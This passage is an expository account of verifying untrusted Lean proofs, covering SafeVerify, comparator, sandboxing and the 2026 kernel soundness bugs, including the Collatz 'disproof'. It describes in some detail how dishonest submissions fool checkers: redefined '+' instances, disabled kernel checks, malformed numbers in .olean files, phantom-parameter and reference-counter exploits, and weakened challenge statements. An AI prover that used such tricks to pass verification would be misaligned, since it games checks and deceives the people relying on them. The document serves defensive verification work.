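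Geoffrey Irving proposed avoiding instances by defining the natural numbers and their arithmetic from scratch and restating the theorem about those. Wieser objected that Lean would treat the new numbers as a different type from `Nat`, however similar their definitions. Irving replied that one can prove the two equivalent, and Dvořák sketched how. Dvořák's version defines new numbers, with addition, multiplication and powers as plain functions without symbols, and then derives the restated theorem from the suspicious one. The derivation needs a lemma that the new addition agrees with `+` on `Nat`. If `+` always gives 0, the derivation fails because the lemma is false: the new addition takes 1 and 1 to 2, while `1 + 1` gives 0.

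Irving then spotted a flaw in the sketch. Dvořák's file starts by importing the suspicious theorem, and the import brings along any macros that redefine `def` or `theorem`. The trusted restatement therefore has to come from a session that has never loaded the suspicious theorem's file, and a separate program has to combine the two.

Statements that use deeper structures are harder. Take this file, which imports mathlib and where ℝ is the real numbers:

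```
local instance discrete : TopologicalSpace ℝ := ⊥

theorem all_continuous (f : ℝ → ℝ) : Continuous f := continuous_bot
```

On the usual reading, the theorem states that every function on the real numbers is continuous, which is false. But continuity depends on a topology, which specifies which sets count as open, and the first line declares the one in which every set is open. Every function is continuous under that topology. Mathlib contains the same line for the natural numbers, where it is the standard choice, so the line is not suspicious in itself.

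The statement here has no `+` or other symbol that would make a reader wonder about instances. `pp.explicit` would still reveal the name `discrete`. But to confirm the honest version from the ground up, a reader would have to trace the usual topology back to a distance, the distance to subtraction and absolute value, and those to mathlib's construction of the real numbers. A cheat could interfere at any level. *Type Checking in Lean 4* warns of an adversary who redefines something so deep that no referee will look at it, or who disguises a changed definition with characters that look like the familiar ones.

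Wieser's objection is strong here, but its strength depends on who wrote the definitions. If the statement's operations all come from a copy of mathlib that the prover couldn't modify, the reader can stop at library names, because other people have already examined the definitions behind them. A program can list the definitions that still need reading by following every name the statement depends on and reporting those the submission introduced. The list for `all_continuous` has one entry, `discrete`, but a theorem about objects the prover defined along the way could have hundreds, and somebody who understands the mathematics has to read them all. For doubtful theorems, the Lean Language Reference likewise recommends examining the statement and every definition it refers to, especially custom notation and type classes.

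Buzzard's argument also assumes that someone reads the statement. A person can do that for one famous theorem, but a company that trains a prover on millions of attempts can't inspect each file, so it needs a trusted copy of every statement and a program that compares the elaborated terms.

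## SafeVerify and comparator: checking a submission against a trusted statement

Rute used the redefined `+` as the opening example in a proposal for an official tool to judge Lean proofs from untrusted sources. The tool would check exported proof terms in a trusted kernel and list the axioms behind each declaration. It would also compare the submission with a reference statement, a copy of the theorem that a trusted party writes in advance with `sorry` in place of the proof. lean4checker already did much of the kernel checking, but the comparison was new.

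Rute's standard was that the tool could reject a few valid proofs it couldn't handle, but must never accept an invalid one. If it did, Lean's developers should respond as they would to a bug in the kernel. Rute also wanted a written specification so that others could build their own versions and prove them correct.

Two prototypes already existed. Rob Lewis's autograder had caught the missing theorem in the DeepSeek example. GasStationManager had written SafeVerify, originally to judge programs that come with proofs of correctness.

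### How SafeVerify compares two files

SafeVerify takes two .olean files, one compiled from the reference file and one from the submission. According to its README, *SafeVerify*, the procedure amounts to this:

```
replay both files through the kernel
for each declaration in the reference file:
  find the declaration of the same name in the submission
  require the same kind (theorem or definition) and the same type
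  if it is a finished definition, require the same body too
for each declaration in the submission:
  require that it depends only on the three standard axioms
reject any definition marked unsafe or partial
```

The last line concerns definitions that Lean exempts from its usual rules. An `unsafe` definition can break the type system, and a `partial` one may run forever.

Rute's `foo` fails the comparison because its type contains `instNatAdd` where the reference statement has `instAddNat`. DeepSeek's vanished theorems fail because the submission has no declaration with the required name, and Limperg's `falso` fails during the replay.

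The comparison has to cover the bodies of definitions because a submission writes them out again. Suppose the task is this false statement:

```
-- reference file
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n
theorem double_two : double 2 = 5 := sorry

-- submission
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n + 1
theorem double_two : double 2 = 5 := rfl
```

The theorem's statement is the same term in both files, and `double` has the same type in both, so a checker can catch the submission only by comparing the body of `double`.

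Some tasks deliberately leave a definition open, such as when a programmer must write a function and then prove something about it. SafeVerify therefore lets a definition's body change if the reference version depends on `sorry`. This can allow too much, because if a finished function `g` calls an unfinished function `f`, then `g` also depends on `sorry` and the submission may rewrite both.

GasStationManager thought that replay handled most of the difficult checking and that the remaining checks were relatively easy. They are easy partly because they run after replay, when the kernel has rebuilt the environment and Lean's axiom collection is reliable.

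### Carneiro's objections

Rute asked Carneiro for an example that would break SafeVerify. Carneiro thought SafeVerify looked "pretty good" but noticed that it replays only the submission's own file and accepts the imports without replaying them. A submission could import a second file by the same author, with declarations that the kernel has never checked.

GasStationManager replied that submissions reached SafeVerify through a website, which saved each one as a single file in a fixed Lean installation, so he could trust the imports. For larger submissions, he suggested replaying every import except those on a list of trusted libraries such as mathlib. Carneiro did not object to skipping imports that a separate run had already checked.

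But replaying the imports doesn't remove all the danger, because a Lean file can contain an `initialize` block, which is code that runs when another program loads the file. Carneiro warned that a block in an imported file would run while the checker was still setting up the environment for the main file. The discussion ended without a remedy.

Carneiro also thought it would be hard to write a formal specification for SafeVerify. The README described its behaviour reasonably well, but he wanted something precise enough to show that when SafeVerify accepts a file, a specific theorem has a proof. Rute's attempt at a specification required the submission to contain at least the constants of the reference file, with the same types, apart from the `sorry`s it fills in. Rute agreed that without a formal version nobody could say whether the tool was correct.

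Part of the difficulty, in Carneiro's view, is that Lean isn't good at handling two environments when neither extends the other. He preferred to put the statement in a trusted file as a definition:

```
def Target : Prop := ∀ n : Nat, n + 0 = n
```

A submission can then prove a theorem in any form, and the kernel only has to confirm that it has type `Target`. This needs no new comparison tool. Rute objected that AI training problems and student assignments don't usually come in this form, and that some leave a definition to be filled in as well as a proof. Carneiro said one could bundle the definition and the theorem into a single object, but admitted that this handles universe levels badly.

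Carneiro's method is logically cleaner, but SafeVerify's works with the problems people already have. The official tool, comparator, adopted SafeVerify's approach to comparison and handles imports and `initialize` blocks by never loading the submission.

### How comparator works

The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, created a repository for this tool on 6 June 2025, a month after Rute's proposal. Henrik Böving wrote it, with feedback from the team behind AIMO, a series of mathematics competitions for AI. The early README, leanprover's *Comparator* (2025), warned that nobody had yet tested it independently. When Rute (2025), in *FRO's new verifier*, asked how it worked, Böving explained that it assumes the challenge is fine and the submission is "arbitrarily evil". (Comparator's name for the reference file is the challenge.)

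The user lists the theorems to check and the axioms to allow. Comparator's current README, the Lean FRO's *Comparator*, then gives these steps:

1. Build the challenge, with `sorry` for each proof, and export it to text with a separate program, lean4export.
2. Build the submission in a sandbox. Its code can read the computer's files but can write only to the project's `.lake` directory, where Lean keeps compiled files, and to `/dev`.
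3. Run lean4export on the result in a second sandbox, this time without write access to `.lake`.
4. Outside the sandbox, parse the text and rebuild the declarations from it.
5. Compare the listed theorems with the challenge, including every definition that their statements use, directly or through other definitions.
6. Check that the proofs use only the allowed axioms.
7. Send the submission's declarations through Lean's kernel, and through other kernels if the user has enabled them.

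Most of this work is for isolation. Böving said the checking logic itself was 176 lines of code and the steps before it took most of the running time.

Comparator exports the challenge before the submission is built. This order matters because the submission's build can write to the directory that holds the compiled challenge.

The export matters even more, because it means Comparator never has to load the submission's memory image or run its `initialize` blocks. An .olean file is full of pointers between objects, and a program that loads it follows them without checking. Each line of a text export introduces a name, an expression or a declaration, and refers to earlier lines by number instead of by pointer. Comparator reads these lines and constructs fresh objects from them.

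lean4export does have to load the .olean, so an attacker could perhaps take control of it. Böving's answer is that the exporter can do nothing except send text to comparator, and that text still has to pass the comparison and the kernel. If everything ran in one process, a successful attack could simply print that the proof was correct.

### Two dishonest submissions

Suppose the challenge contains `theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := sorry`. The statement is false, so comparator should reject every submission.

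Rute's submission redefines `+` as multiplication and gives a valid proof of the resulting statement. Another submission uses a metaprogram to turn off the kernel check and store a theorem `foo` with the right statement but the proof `Eq.refl 1`, which proves only that 1 = 1.

| Step | `+` redefined | Kernel check off |
|---|---|---|
| Build | succeeds | succeeds |
| Export and parsing | succeeds | succeeds |
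| Statement | differs: `instNatAdd` for `instAddNat` | matches |
| Axioms | would pass | pass |
| Kernel | would accept | rejects: the proof has the wrong type |

The statement check and the kernel check would each catch a different one of these two frauds. If a submission contains no `foo`, as in the DeepSeek case, comparator doesn't accept it because there is nothing to match with the challenge.

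A more ambitious attack might replace Lean's core library with a version in which `instAddNat` itself stands for multiplication. The two statements would then match name for name, but comparator would still find the difference because it follows names to their definitions. Joseph Myers asked about such attacks in October 2025, and Böving conceded a small gap. A submission might alter a part of the core library that its proof uses but the challenge's statement doesn't. This is dangerous because the kernel treats certain core declarations specially, and that treatment is correct only if they have their usual meaning. Comparator now compares those declarations even if they don't appear in the challenge.

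The comparison is syntactic, so the two terms must be identical. Myers saw some advantage in comparing up to definitional equality, which would tolerate harmless changes, such as Lean finding the same instance by another route. Syntactic comparison is better when a problem requires the answer in an exact form, because it rejects an expression that computes to the right number but is written differently.

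A strict comparison can reject an honest submission. Lean creates auxiliary declarations as it processes a file, and these can depend on earlier parts of the file, so identical text in two files may elaborate to different terms. Looser comparisons can also reject valid proofs. In Rute (2025), *Does anyone use Comparator?*, Thomas Zhu reported that his team's check, which used definitional equality, occasionally rejected a good proof because the submission began with `open Classical`, a line that changes which instances Lean finds. Rute's proposal had accepted the inconvenience of incorrect rejections.

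In October 2025, Böving measured the process at 20 seconds on one processor core for a proof about an Erdős problem. He told Rute that comparator rechecks all of mathlib, but the official kernel needs about half an hour to check the whole library, so 20 seconds is far too short. Comparator probably exports only the listed theorems and their dependencies.

Limperg asked for a faster mode that would accept mathlib's compiled files without checking them. Böving saw a way to do this by exporting trusted theorems as axioms and adding them to the allowed list, which would skip their proofs. But he didn't want it in the official tool, because people would have to ask which kind of check a proof had passed. Niels Voss suggested that a fast version should at least have a different name, so that a flaw in it wouldn't damage the full version's reputation.

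### The malformed number of January 2026

At the start of January 2026, James Hanson spent several hours getting comparator to run, mostly because of mismatched versions of Lean and its tools. Two days later, Hanson posted a short file that seemed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem (*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, 2026). The file's axiom report listed only `propext`. Both lean4checker and SafeVerify accepted the file, but comparator rejected it.

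The fault was that Hanson's file stored an invalid object in place of a natural number. The kernel's built-in arithmetic routine works directly on numbers as they are represented in memory. When the kernel compared this object with an ordinary number, the routine gave contradictory answers, which were enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

lean4checker and SafeVerify used the .olean file, which reproduces the object exactly as it was in memory, and sent it to the same kernel for the same wrong answers. Comparator had lean4export write the number out as text first. A row of digits always stands for some natural number, so after parsing, the proof was about an ordinary number. One of the two comparisons was then false, and the kernel rejected the proof. Comparator needed no rule against malformed numbers, because its text format has no way to express one.

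Rute asked whether the proof was valid. Hanson called it "a valid proof in the same sense that missingno is a real pokemon". Missingno is a character that appears in an old Pokémon game because of a glitch.

GasStationManager repaired SafeVerify within six hours. SafeVerify was already meant to reject `unsafe` definitions like the one in Hanson's file, but it checked for them after replay, which skips `unsafe` and `partial` definitions, so the check missed them. It now checks before replay. GasStationManager also made the ban on `partial` definitions optional, because Aaron Liu pointed out that they don't threaten soundness and people use them to write tactics.

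The repair blocks the route Hanson took but doesn't examine the stored objects themselves. Böving thought the natural numbers were a "red herring". Someone who writes an .olean file by hand could make an expression point to the wrong part of memory, or falsify a cached value that the kernel uses without recomputing. Böving suspected that nobody had done so only because few people in the Lean community had both the skill and the inclination. No program can check every pointer before following it, so he thought the only reliable defence was to treat .olean files as hostile input and never load them.

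GasStationManager agreed that comparator's way was safer but still thought the kernel was at fault. He argued that if Lean's developers want the kernel to do fast arithmetic, they should make that arithmetic robust. He also asked who decides what counts as malformed. Böving defined an object as well formed if safe Lean code could have built it with the ordinary constructors. The kernel assumes that every object it receives is well formed. This assumption keeps Lean fast and always holds for an honest user.

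Böving's argument is the stronger one for hostile files. A check for bad numbers would have stopped Hanson's example but not the other kinds of bad object. Parsing from text excludes all of them, provided that the parser is itself ordinary safe Lean code.

Vlad Tsyrklevich wondered why anyone except AI companies should care. He was more worried that reading someone's proof in an editor means running their code on his own computer. Böving mentioned automated competitions and the need for a judge to point to when people online claim to have broken Lean. Hanson thought he could in principle have used his file to collect bounties from TheoremMarketplace, a site that offered them for proofs and used SafeVerify. The bounties were in play money because the site's creator, Vadim Fomin, hadn't been confident that the checking was robust.

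### The assumption about earlier builds

Comparator's guarantee comes with conditions. The README asks users to confirm that:

- they control or trust the challenge, everything it imports and the project's build configuration;
- they have never compiled the submission, or any other potentially hostile file, in the place where they run the check;
- the sandboxing program, landrun, works correctly and the submission can't escape from it;
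- they aren't running comparator from an account with administrator privileges;
- the kernel is correct, or at least one of the kernels if they use several.

Boris Alexeev, who has used AI on many Erdős problems, noticed the condition about earlier builds. He works on each solution for a long time, so he has nearly always compiled it by the time it is finished. An ordinary build has no sandbox, so a metaprogram could edit the challenge while the solution compiles. Comparator would then check the submission against the altered challenge and accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

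Chris Henson thought that deleting the `.lake` directory or working in a fresh copy of the project would be enough. Deleting `.lake` removes tampered compiled files, but it doesn't restore a challenge whose source text has changed. A fresh copy restores it, if the computer itself hasn't been compromised. Rute suggested keeping the challenge in a public repository, letting the author compile as often as needed, and combining the two files for the final check on a machine that has never run the submission.

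In December 2025, Rute also argued that running comparator after breaking this rule is still much better than not running it, since the rule protects against attacks that AI could not yet carry out. AI agents have become much better at finding holes in software since then, so it is worth the small expense of using a machine that has never run the submission.

The sandbox, landrun, relies on a Linux feature with a vulnerability that Linux 7.1 is due to fix. Until then, users have to start comparator through an additional command that blocks the vulnerability. landrun also restricts comparator to Linux, which Rute found onerous. Installation has become easier, though. The instructions in the Lean Language Reference are now to run `lake comparator`, with the flag `--paranoid` to check the proof with several independently written kernels. Lewis's *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, one of the two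 prototypes from 2025, uses comparator to confirm its verdicts.

A reader can avoid both the sandbox and the earlier builds by starting from someone else's export. This became practical with the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), published the same day, contains the exported proof and a challenge that states five theorems and imports only mathlib. The main theorem's type is mathlib's own definition `RiemannHypothesis`, the form Carneiro had suggested 18 months earlier.

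| | Challenge | Submission |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the export | 351 MB | 61.6 GB |
| Declarations | 51,692 | 1,468,418 |

Anyone with about 100 GB of memory can run comparator on these two files. None of Alpöge's code runs on the reader's computer, so it can't tamper with anything. The reader still needs to trust the challenge file, which Sutherland confirmed was identical to one published by another group.

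By that evening, comparator had passed the statements and axioms, but the kernels were still running. The checker con-leche, which has a separate implementation of the same comparison, had already confirmed all five theorems. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that both tools had matched Alpöge's theorem to mathlib's statement, and certified the proof as correct.

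### When the challenge is wrong

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case for comparator in one respect, because its statement takes two lines and experts had examined those lines and the definitions behind them long before anyone had a proof. Rute expected many challenges to contain mistakes, and many proofs to arrive without a challenge, so that somebody would have to extract one from the submission. Böving called automatic extraction "an easy trap", because comparator relies completely on the challenge and the extracted version would come from the untrusted party. Rute proposed instead writing the statement from scratch, without looking at the submission, and then using the submitted theorem to prove it.

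A mistake can make a challenge too strong or too weak. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero. It is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no submission can pass and the mistake is soon noticed. A challenge that is too weak can go unnoticed, because an easy proof passes and looks like success. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately weakened Goldbach's conjecture by replacing an equation with a natural-number subtraction that has to equal 0. This lets 3 and 3 serve as the two primes for every even number from 6 upwards, and the proof passed all six kernel checks.

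This can happen without any intent to deceive. One of the papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. The accompanying Lean file, in a folder of comparator challenges, states only a corollary from the paper. A positive verdict from comparator would therefore verify the corollary but not the conjecture.

For some theorems, even an expert can't tell from a quick read whether the challenge states the theorem correctly. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on more than 10,000 lines beyond mathlib. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's post mentions no one who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. According to the post, the existence of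 the proof is by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is reasonable evidence that the statement isn't accidentally false, but weaker evidence that it isn't accidentally too easy, although a mistake in such a detailed list of groups would more often make the theorem false than trivial.

Challenges that leave a definition open need a human judge even when they contain no mistake. The first version of comparator rejected any submission that changed a definition used in the statement. Comparator now lets the user name "definition holes" for the submission to fill, and checks only that the name, type and universe levels match and that the result passes the kernel. The README gives an example of how a submission can abuse this. A challenge asks whether a conjecture is true by leaving a proposition `ChallengeSolution` open and requiring a proof that the conjecture holds exactly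 when `ChallengeSolution` does. The intended answer is `True` or `False`, but a submission can fill the hole with the conjecture itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this, so a person has to check how the submission filled the hole.

### Faults that survive the export

The remaining condition is that the kernel is correct. Exporting to text removes malformed objects but preserves well-formed declarations exactly, including any that the kernel wrongly accepts.

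Both kinds of fault appeared in the summer of 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists the kernel bugs fixed in that August's release and notes for most of them whether comparator's users were at risk. Several soundness bugs did not affect these users, but two bugs in the kernel's rules for inductive types did. A false proof that exploited either one would have passed the statement check, the axiom check and the official kernel, and comparator would have accepted it unless the user had also enabled a second kernel such as nanoda.

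## The Collatz "disproof" of 2026: when the kernel itself was missing a check

One of those two bugs had already produced a false theorem. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean repository that seemed to disprove the Collatz conjecture. Collatz conjectured that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody had found an exception, but a disproof wasn't absurd. As Paulson pointed out that week, language models had recently become quite good at finding counterexamples.

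According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Kumar had produced the proof with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda, the main external checker, accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the repository to a small proof of `False` and opened an issue on Lean's bug tracker. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later and released it the same day.

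The fault had nothing to do with the Collatz conjecture. It would have let Kumar "prove" the conjecture just as well.

### A check that only the elaborator made

The kernel mishandled some nested inductive types. An inductive type is nested if its own definition places it inside another type, as in this definition of a tree:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

Each node holds a list of smaller trees. To deal with this, the kernel rewrites the definition as two types that refer to each other, using a special copy of `List` that can hold only trees:

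```
mutual
  inductive Tree where
    | node : TreeList → Tree
  inductive TreeList where
    | nil : TreeList
    | cons : Tree → TreeList → TreeList
end
```

It checks this simpler definition, works out the induction rule for it, and translates the result back.

The copying can lose information. `List` has one parameter, the type of its members, and its constructors use that parameter, so it reappears in the copy. But some types have a phantom parameter, which none of their constructors use. A programmer might use one as a label to distinguish lengths in metres from lengths in feet. When the kernel copied such a type, it dropped the expression that the definition had supplied for the phantom parameter. The kernel then checked only the copy, so it missed any type error in the dropped expression.

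The elaborator does check that expression, so such a definition in an ordinary file produces an error. The fault can be reached only if a metaprogram builds the definition and sends it directly to the kernel. De Moura calls the fault an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's theory. The theory requires the expression to be well typed, but the kernel didn't enforce this.

Replaying through the same kernel did not help, and neither did exporting the definition to text. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that someone could exploit the bug even against a user of comparator.

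The first fix made the kernel check the types of these expressions. Arthur Adjedj raised a related case, and a second change, released in August, makes the kernel reject any definition in which the new type occurs with parameters other than its own. As with the first bug, only the elaborator had enforced this rule before the change.

### Two bugs in one proof

nanoda, Chris Bailey's Rust kernel, doesn't have the official kernel's bug. It did check the expression that the official kernel ignored. But the copy that accepted Kumar's proof had an unrelated bug in its handling of projections, which are expressions that take one component out of a structured object. A projection names the type of that object, and nanoda didn't verify the name. Kumar's proof was an exact fit for both faults: in the place that the official kernel never inspected, it had an expression that the old nanoda accepted.

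Jeremy Chen had already reported the projection bug, and it had been fixed a week before Gopinathan filed his report. An up-to-date version of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since it took two distinct bugs to get past two kernels, but that users need current versions of both. I would put less weight on the need for two bugs than he seems to.

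Using two kernels protects better against honest mistakes than against a deliberate search for bugs. If each kernel wrongly accepts one honest mistake in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will accept only one in a million. But a person or program searching for bugs doesn't encounter them at random. It has to find one in each kernel and a way to combine them, so the effort roughly adds up instead of multiplying. Combining them was easier here because the official kernel completely ignored one position, which could therefore hold whatever nanoda would accept.

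Kumar thought the timing of the two discoveries was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner proposed that both bugs were found at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had become available.

lean4lean, the kernel that Carneiro wrote in Lean, had the same bug as the official one, because Carneiro had ported its treatment of inductive types from the official code. A different author and a different programming language therefore don't guarantee independence. Carneiro is also proving that lean4lean correctly implements Lean's type theory. That proof didn't yet cover inductive types, and de Moura thinks the attempt to extend it to them would have exposed the bug.

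### Should Lean restrict metaprograms?

Since only a metaprogram could reach the fault, some people suggested removing or restricting metaprogramming, which de Moura called "misguided". The elaborator is untrusted by design, so soundness can't depend on the elaborator never building a bad term. An attacker can also bypass it by writing an .olean file directly or modifying the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject badly typed declarations by itself, in its own process.

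He is right about the kernel, but a narrower restriction can still be useful to someone who controls what a prover may submit. If a model can only fill in a proof using a fixed list of ordinary tactics, it can't send its own definition to the kernel, so Kumar's method doesn't work. But this depends on enforcing the list correctly, and it doesn't protect a reader who receives a finished library from a stranger.

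### A month of kernel bugs

Three days before Kumar published his repository, Lean's developers released Lean 4.32.1 to fix another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. After Gopinathan's report, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the developers search the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity. By 1 August the search had led to six more fixes.

The Lean Language Reference classifies three of those six as definite soundness bugs and a fourth as a possible one. Only one of them put comparator's users at risk. The kernel had failed to recognize that some universe-level expressions could mean `Prop`, the universe of propositions.

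Selsam then reported three more ways to prove `False`, found with OpenAI's internal models. On 24 August, de Moura published a second postmortem, about the bug hunt. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes the three faults.

One bug was in how the kernel cached past comparisons. The kernel often checks whether two terms are equal by definition. Its test never accepts unequal terms, but it sometimes fails to recognize equal ones. To save time, the kernel grouped terms it had found equal. If it had matched *a* with *b* and *b* with *c*, it would then report *a* and *c* as equal, even if a direct comparison would have failed. These results were mathematically correct, but the same comparison could fail at first and succeed later. A crafted input used this inconsistency to make the kernel generate an induction rule whose type disagreed with how the rule computes, and then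 to derive `False`. An OpenAI agent produced two different exploits. The kernel now caches only the pairs it has compared directly.

Another fault affected the rule against extracting data from proofs. Lean needs this rule because it treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, and without it two "equal" proofs could yield the numbers 0 and 1. The kernel applied the rule only after testing whether it was dealing with a proposition. If it couldn't simplify a type far enough to tell, the test returned false instead of raising an error, and the kernel skipped the rule. The developers had to fix this twice because another file contained a copy of the test.

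The last fault was in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory while a Lean program or the official kernel runs. The runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object when none remain. The counter has 32 bits, and an attacker could make it overflow on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. The kernel would then use memory that the runtime had already freed, and the attacker could use this to prove `False`.

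Between 22 July and 21 August, the developers released fixes for eight definite soundness faults, including Hulin's and Kumar's. Lean verification is still informative for ordinary work, although Xena mentions people who took the July bug as a sign that it reveals little. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the three August faults need deliberately constructed input and don't matter to a project that only elaborates its own code. But they matter for proofs from untrusted sources, including unreviewed proofs by AI.

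### Paulson's spare car

Two days after the fix, Paulson compared stored proofs to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere on a trailer, only to find when the first car breaks down that the spare doesn't work either. nanoda's failure on the Collatz proof seemed to confirm his doubts about independent checkers.

The evidence soon became more mixed. The table lists the 2026 faults for which Lean's developers have reported nanoda's results. It omits five of the six faults from OpenAI's July search.

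| Fault in Lean | nanoda |
|---|---|
| Phantom parameters (Collatz) | free of the bug, but an old version accepted Kumar's proof |
| Universe levels that could mean `Prop` | caught it |
| Inconsistent equality answers | caught both exploits |
| Test for propositions | accepted the false proof |
| Reference counter | unaffected |

De Moura reported on 1 August that nanoda caught all six mistakes from the July search. The universe-level bug is the best answer to Paulson, because it put comparator's users at risk and nanoda would have stopped a proof that exploited it.

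OpenAI's models found these faults by searching, though, not through a disagreement between nanoda and the official kernel, so Paulson could still say that second checkers have a poor record of discovering bugs. But a user who receives a false proof needs a checker to reject it, whoever discovered the bug. Nanoda did this well, with one clear failure in August. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean doesn't have the bug behind that failure, although it did have the Collatz bug, which nanoda didn't.

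Paulson's other argument is about the size of the kernel, and the faults of 2026 support it. Lean's kernel has inductive types built in. Isabelle and the HOL systems start from a few basic principles and derive inductive types and recursive functions from them. This takes much more work, but a mistake in the derivation can't cause a contradiction because it happens outside the kernel. Paulson wasn't sure why systems like Lean couldn't do the same. The Collatz bug came from the kernel's built-in support for inductive types, as did several of the other bugs repaired that summer.

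Breitner thinks the worries about the theory of nested types are exaggerated, but agrees that the bookkeeping in the code is intricate and prone to bugs. In August he released lean-inductive-models, a tool that does much of what Paulson had in mind. It constructs any inductive type in Lean from five basic ones and proves the expected rules as ordinary theorems. The tool catches both exploits of the equality fault. The types it constructs don't simply replace the built-in ones, because the kernel applies the built-in types' rules automatically when it computes, whereas a proof has to cite a theorem. Adjedj is now simplifying the kernel's logic, which should also make new checkers easier to write.

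### The Kernel Arena

Lean's developers added the Collatz exploit to the Lean Kernel Arena, which also serves as a shared record of past faults. The Arena tests each checker on the 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases for which either answer is acceptable. A checker may decline a test, and a crash or timeout counts as declining. The Arena ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, and then by speed.

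By late November 2026 the Arena had 36 checkers, including versions in COBOL, Fortran and TeX. Twenty-seven of them accepted none of the invalid proofs. Only one checker wrongly accepts `nested-unused-param`, a test that, judging by its name, covers the check missing in July. Four others give no verdict on it. nanoda now rejects `proj-of-stuck-prop`, a test that matches the fault it shared with the official kernel in August.

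A perfect score means a kernel avoids the mistakes people have thought to test. The official kernel would presumably have passed such a suite in June, before anyone had written tests for the July and August bugs.

### con-leche, a kernel with a consistency proof

Breitner wanted a checker that could rule out unknown mistakes too. On 30 July he asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to modify nanoda so that it would justify every step in set theory.

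The idea is to give each Lean expression $e$ a meaning, written $[e]$. A type means a set, and a term of that type means a member of the set. Whenever the checker determines that $e$ has type $t$, it must prove $[e] \in [t]$. Whenever it treats $e$ and $e'$ as equal, it must prove $[e] = [e']$. `False` has no proofs, so it means the empty set. If the checker accepted a proof $p$ of `False`, $[p]$ would be a member of the empty set, which is impossible.

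Within a few weeks, the modified checker could handle a sizeable part of mathlib, but Breitner decided it would never be fast enough. One problem was function application, the most common step in any computation. In set theory, knowing that `f a` belongs to some set doesn't establish that `a` is in the domain of `f`, so the checker had to work out the types again each time just to write its justification. Breitner called this extra work the "certification tax" and abandoned the design.

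con-leche, which Lean's developers shipped in October, has a single proof about the checker itself. As de Moura explains, the proof establishes that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning an assignment of sets like the one above. It follows Carneiro's earlier model of Lean's type theory. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. A proof about a program takes no time when the program runs, and con-leche is in fact faster than the official kernel. In October it needed 0.69 times as many instructions to check mathlib, and in the Arena's current round it needs about half.

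This rules out programming mistakes of the kind that caused the Collatz bug, including any not yet found. The proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent, an assumption that would worry few mathematicians. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

A more practical worry is that an AI wrote the proof and the official kernel, which has had recent bugs, checked it. But other kernels can check it too. Both nanoda and lean4lean accept the Arena's 669 MB test `con-leche`, which appears to be an export of the checker and its proof. Someone also has to read the theorem to confirm that it expresses consistency correctly, because a kernel can't check that.

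The theorem doesn't guarantee that con-leche will accept every valid proof. In the Arena, con-leche gives no wrong answers but declines three of the invalid proofs and six of the valid ones, including all of Cedar, a large Lean project.

### What the proof leaves to the compiler

The consistency proof covers con-leche's source code as Lean's logic defines it, but the computer runs a compiled version that relies on Lean's runtime and a library for large integers. A bug in the compiler, the runtime or the library could make the program behave differently from the definition that Claude proved correct.

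Gopinathan reports one such bug in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). He tested a verified Lean implementation of the compression library zlib with automatically generated inputs and found a buffer overflow, a memory error, in the Lean runtime underneath it. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) reports another, which the security company Trail of Bits found while using GPT-5.6 to try out a method of code review. At astronomically large positions, the compiled version of Lean's function for cutting a piece out of a string didn't match its logical definition. Ilunga used the mismatch to get blue check marks beside a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel's logic was not at fault, and the axiom report exposes the trick.

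To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust kernel called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron refines con-leche's algorithm, meaning that con-ron should accept a proof only if the algorithm does. The Rust version has a different compiler and runtime, and de Moura considers it very unlikely that both would contain the same bug. Running the two kernels together therefore protects against most of what the consistency proof leaves out. It gives less protection against a mistake in the statement of the consistency theorem, because con-ron relies on the same theorem.

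The command `lake check --paranoid` runs all the kernels that come with Lean:

| Kernel | Language | Origin | Consistency proof | Time for mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| official | C++ | Lean's developers | no | 33.7 minutes |
| nanoda | Rust | written independently | no | 16.0 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | follows the official kernel closely | in progress | 40.3 minutes |
| con-leche | Lean | new design | yes | 17.0 minutes |
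| con-ron | Rust | translated from con-leche | through con-leche | 9.6 minutes |

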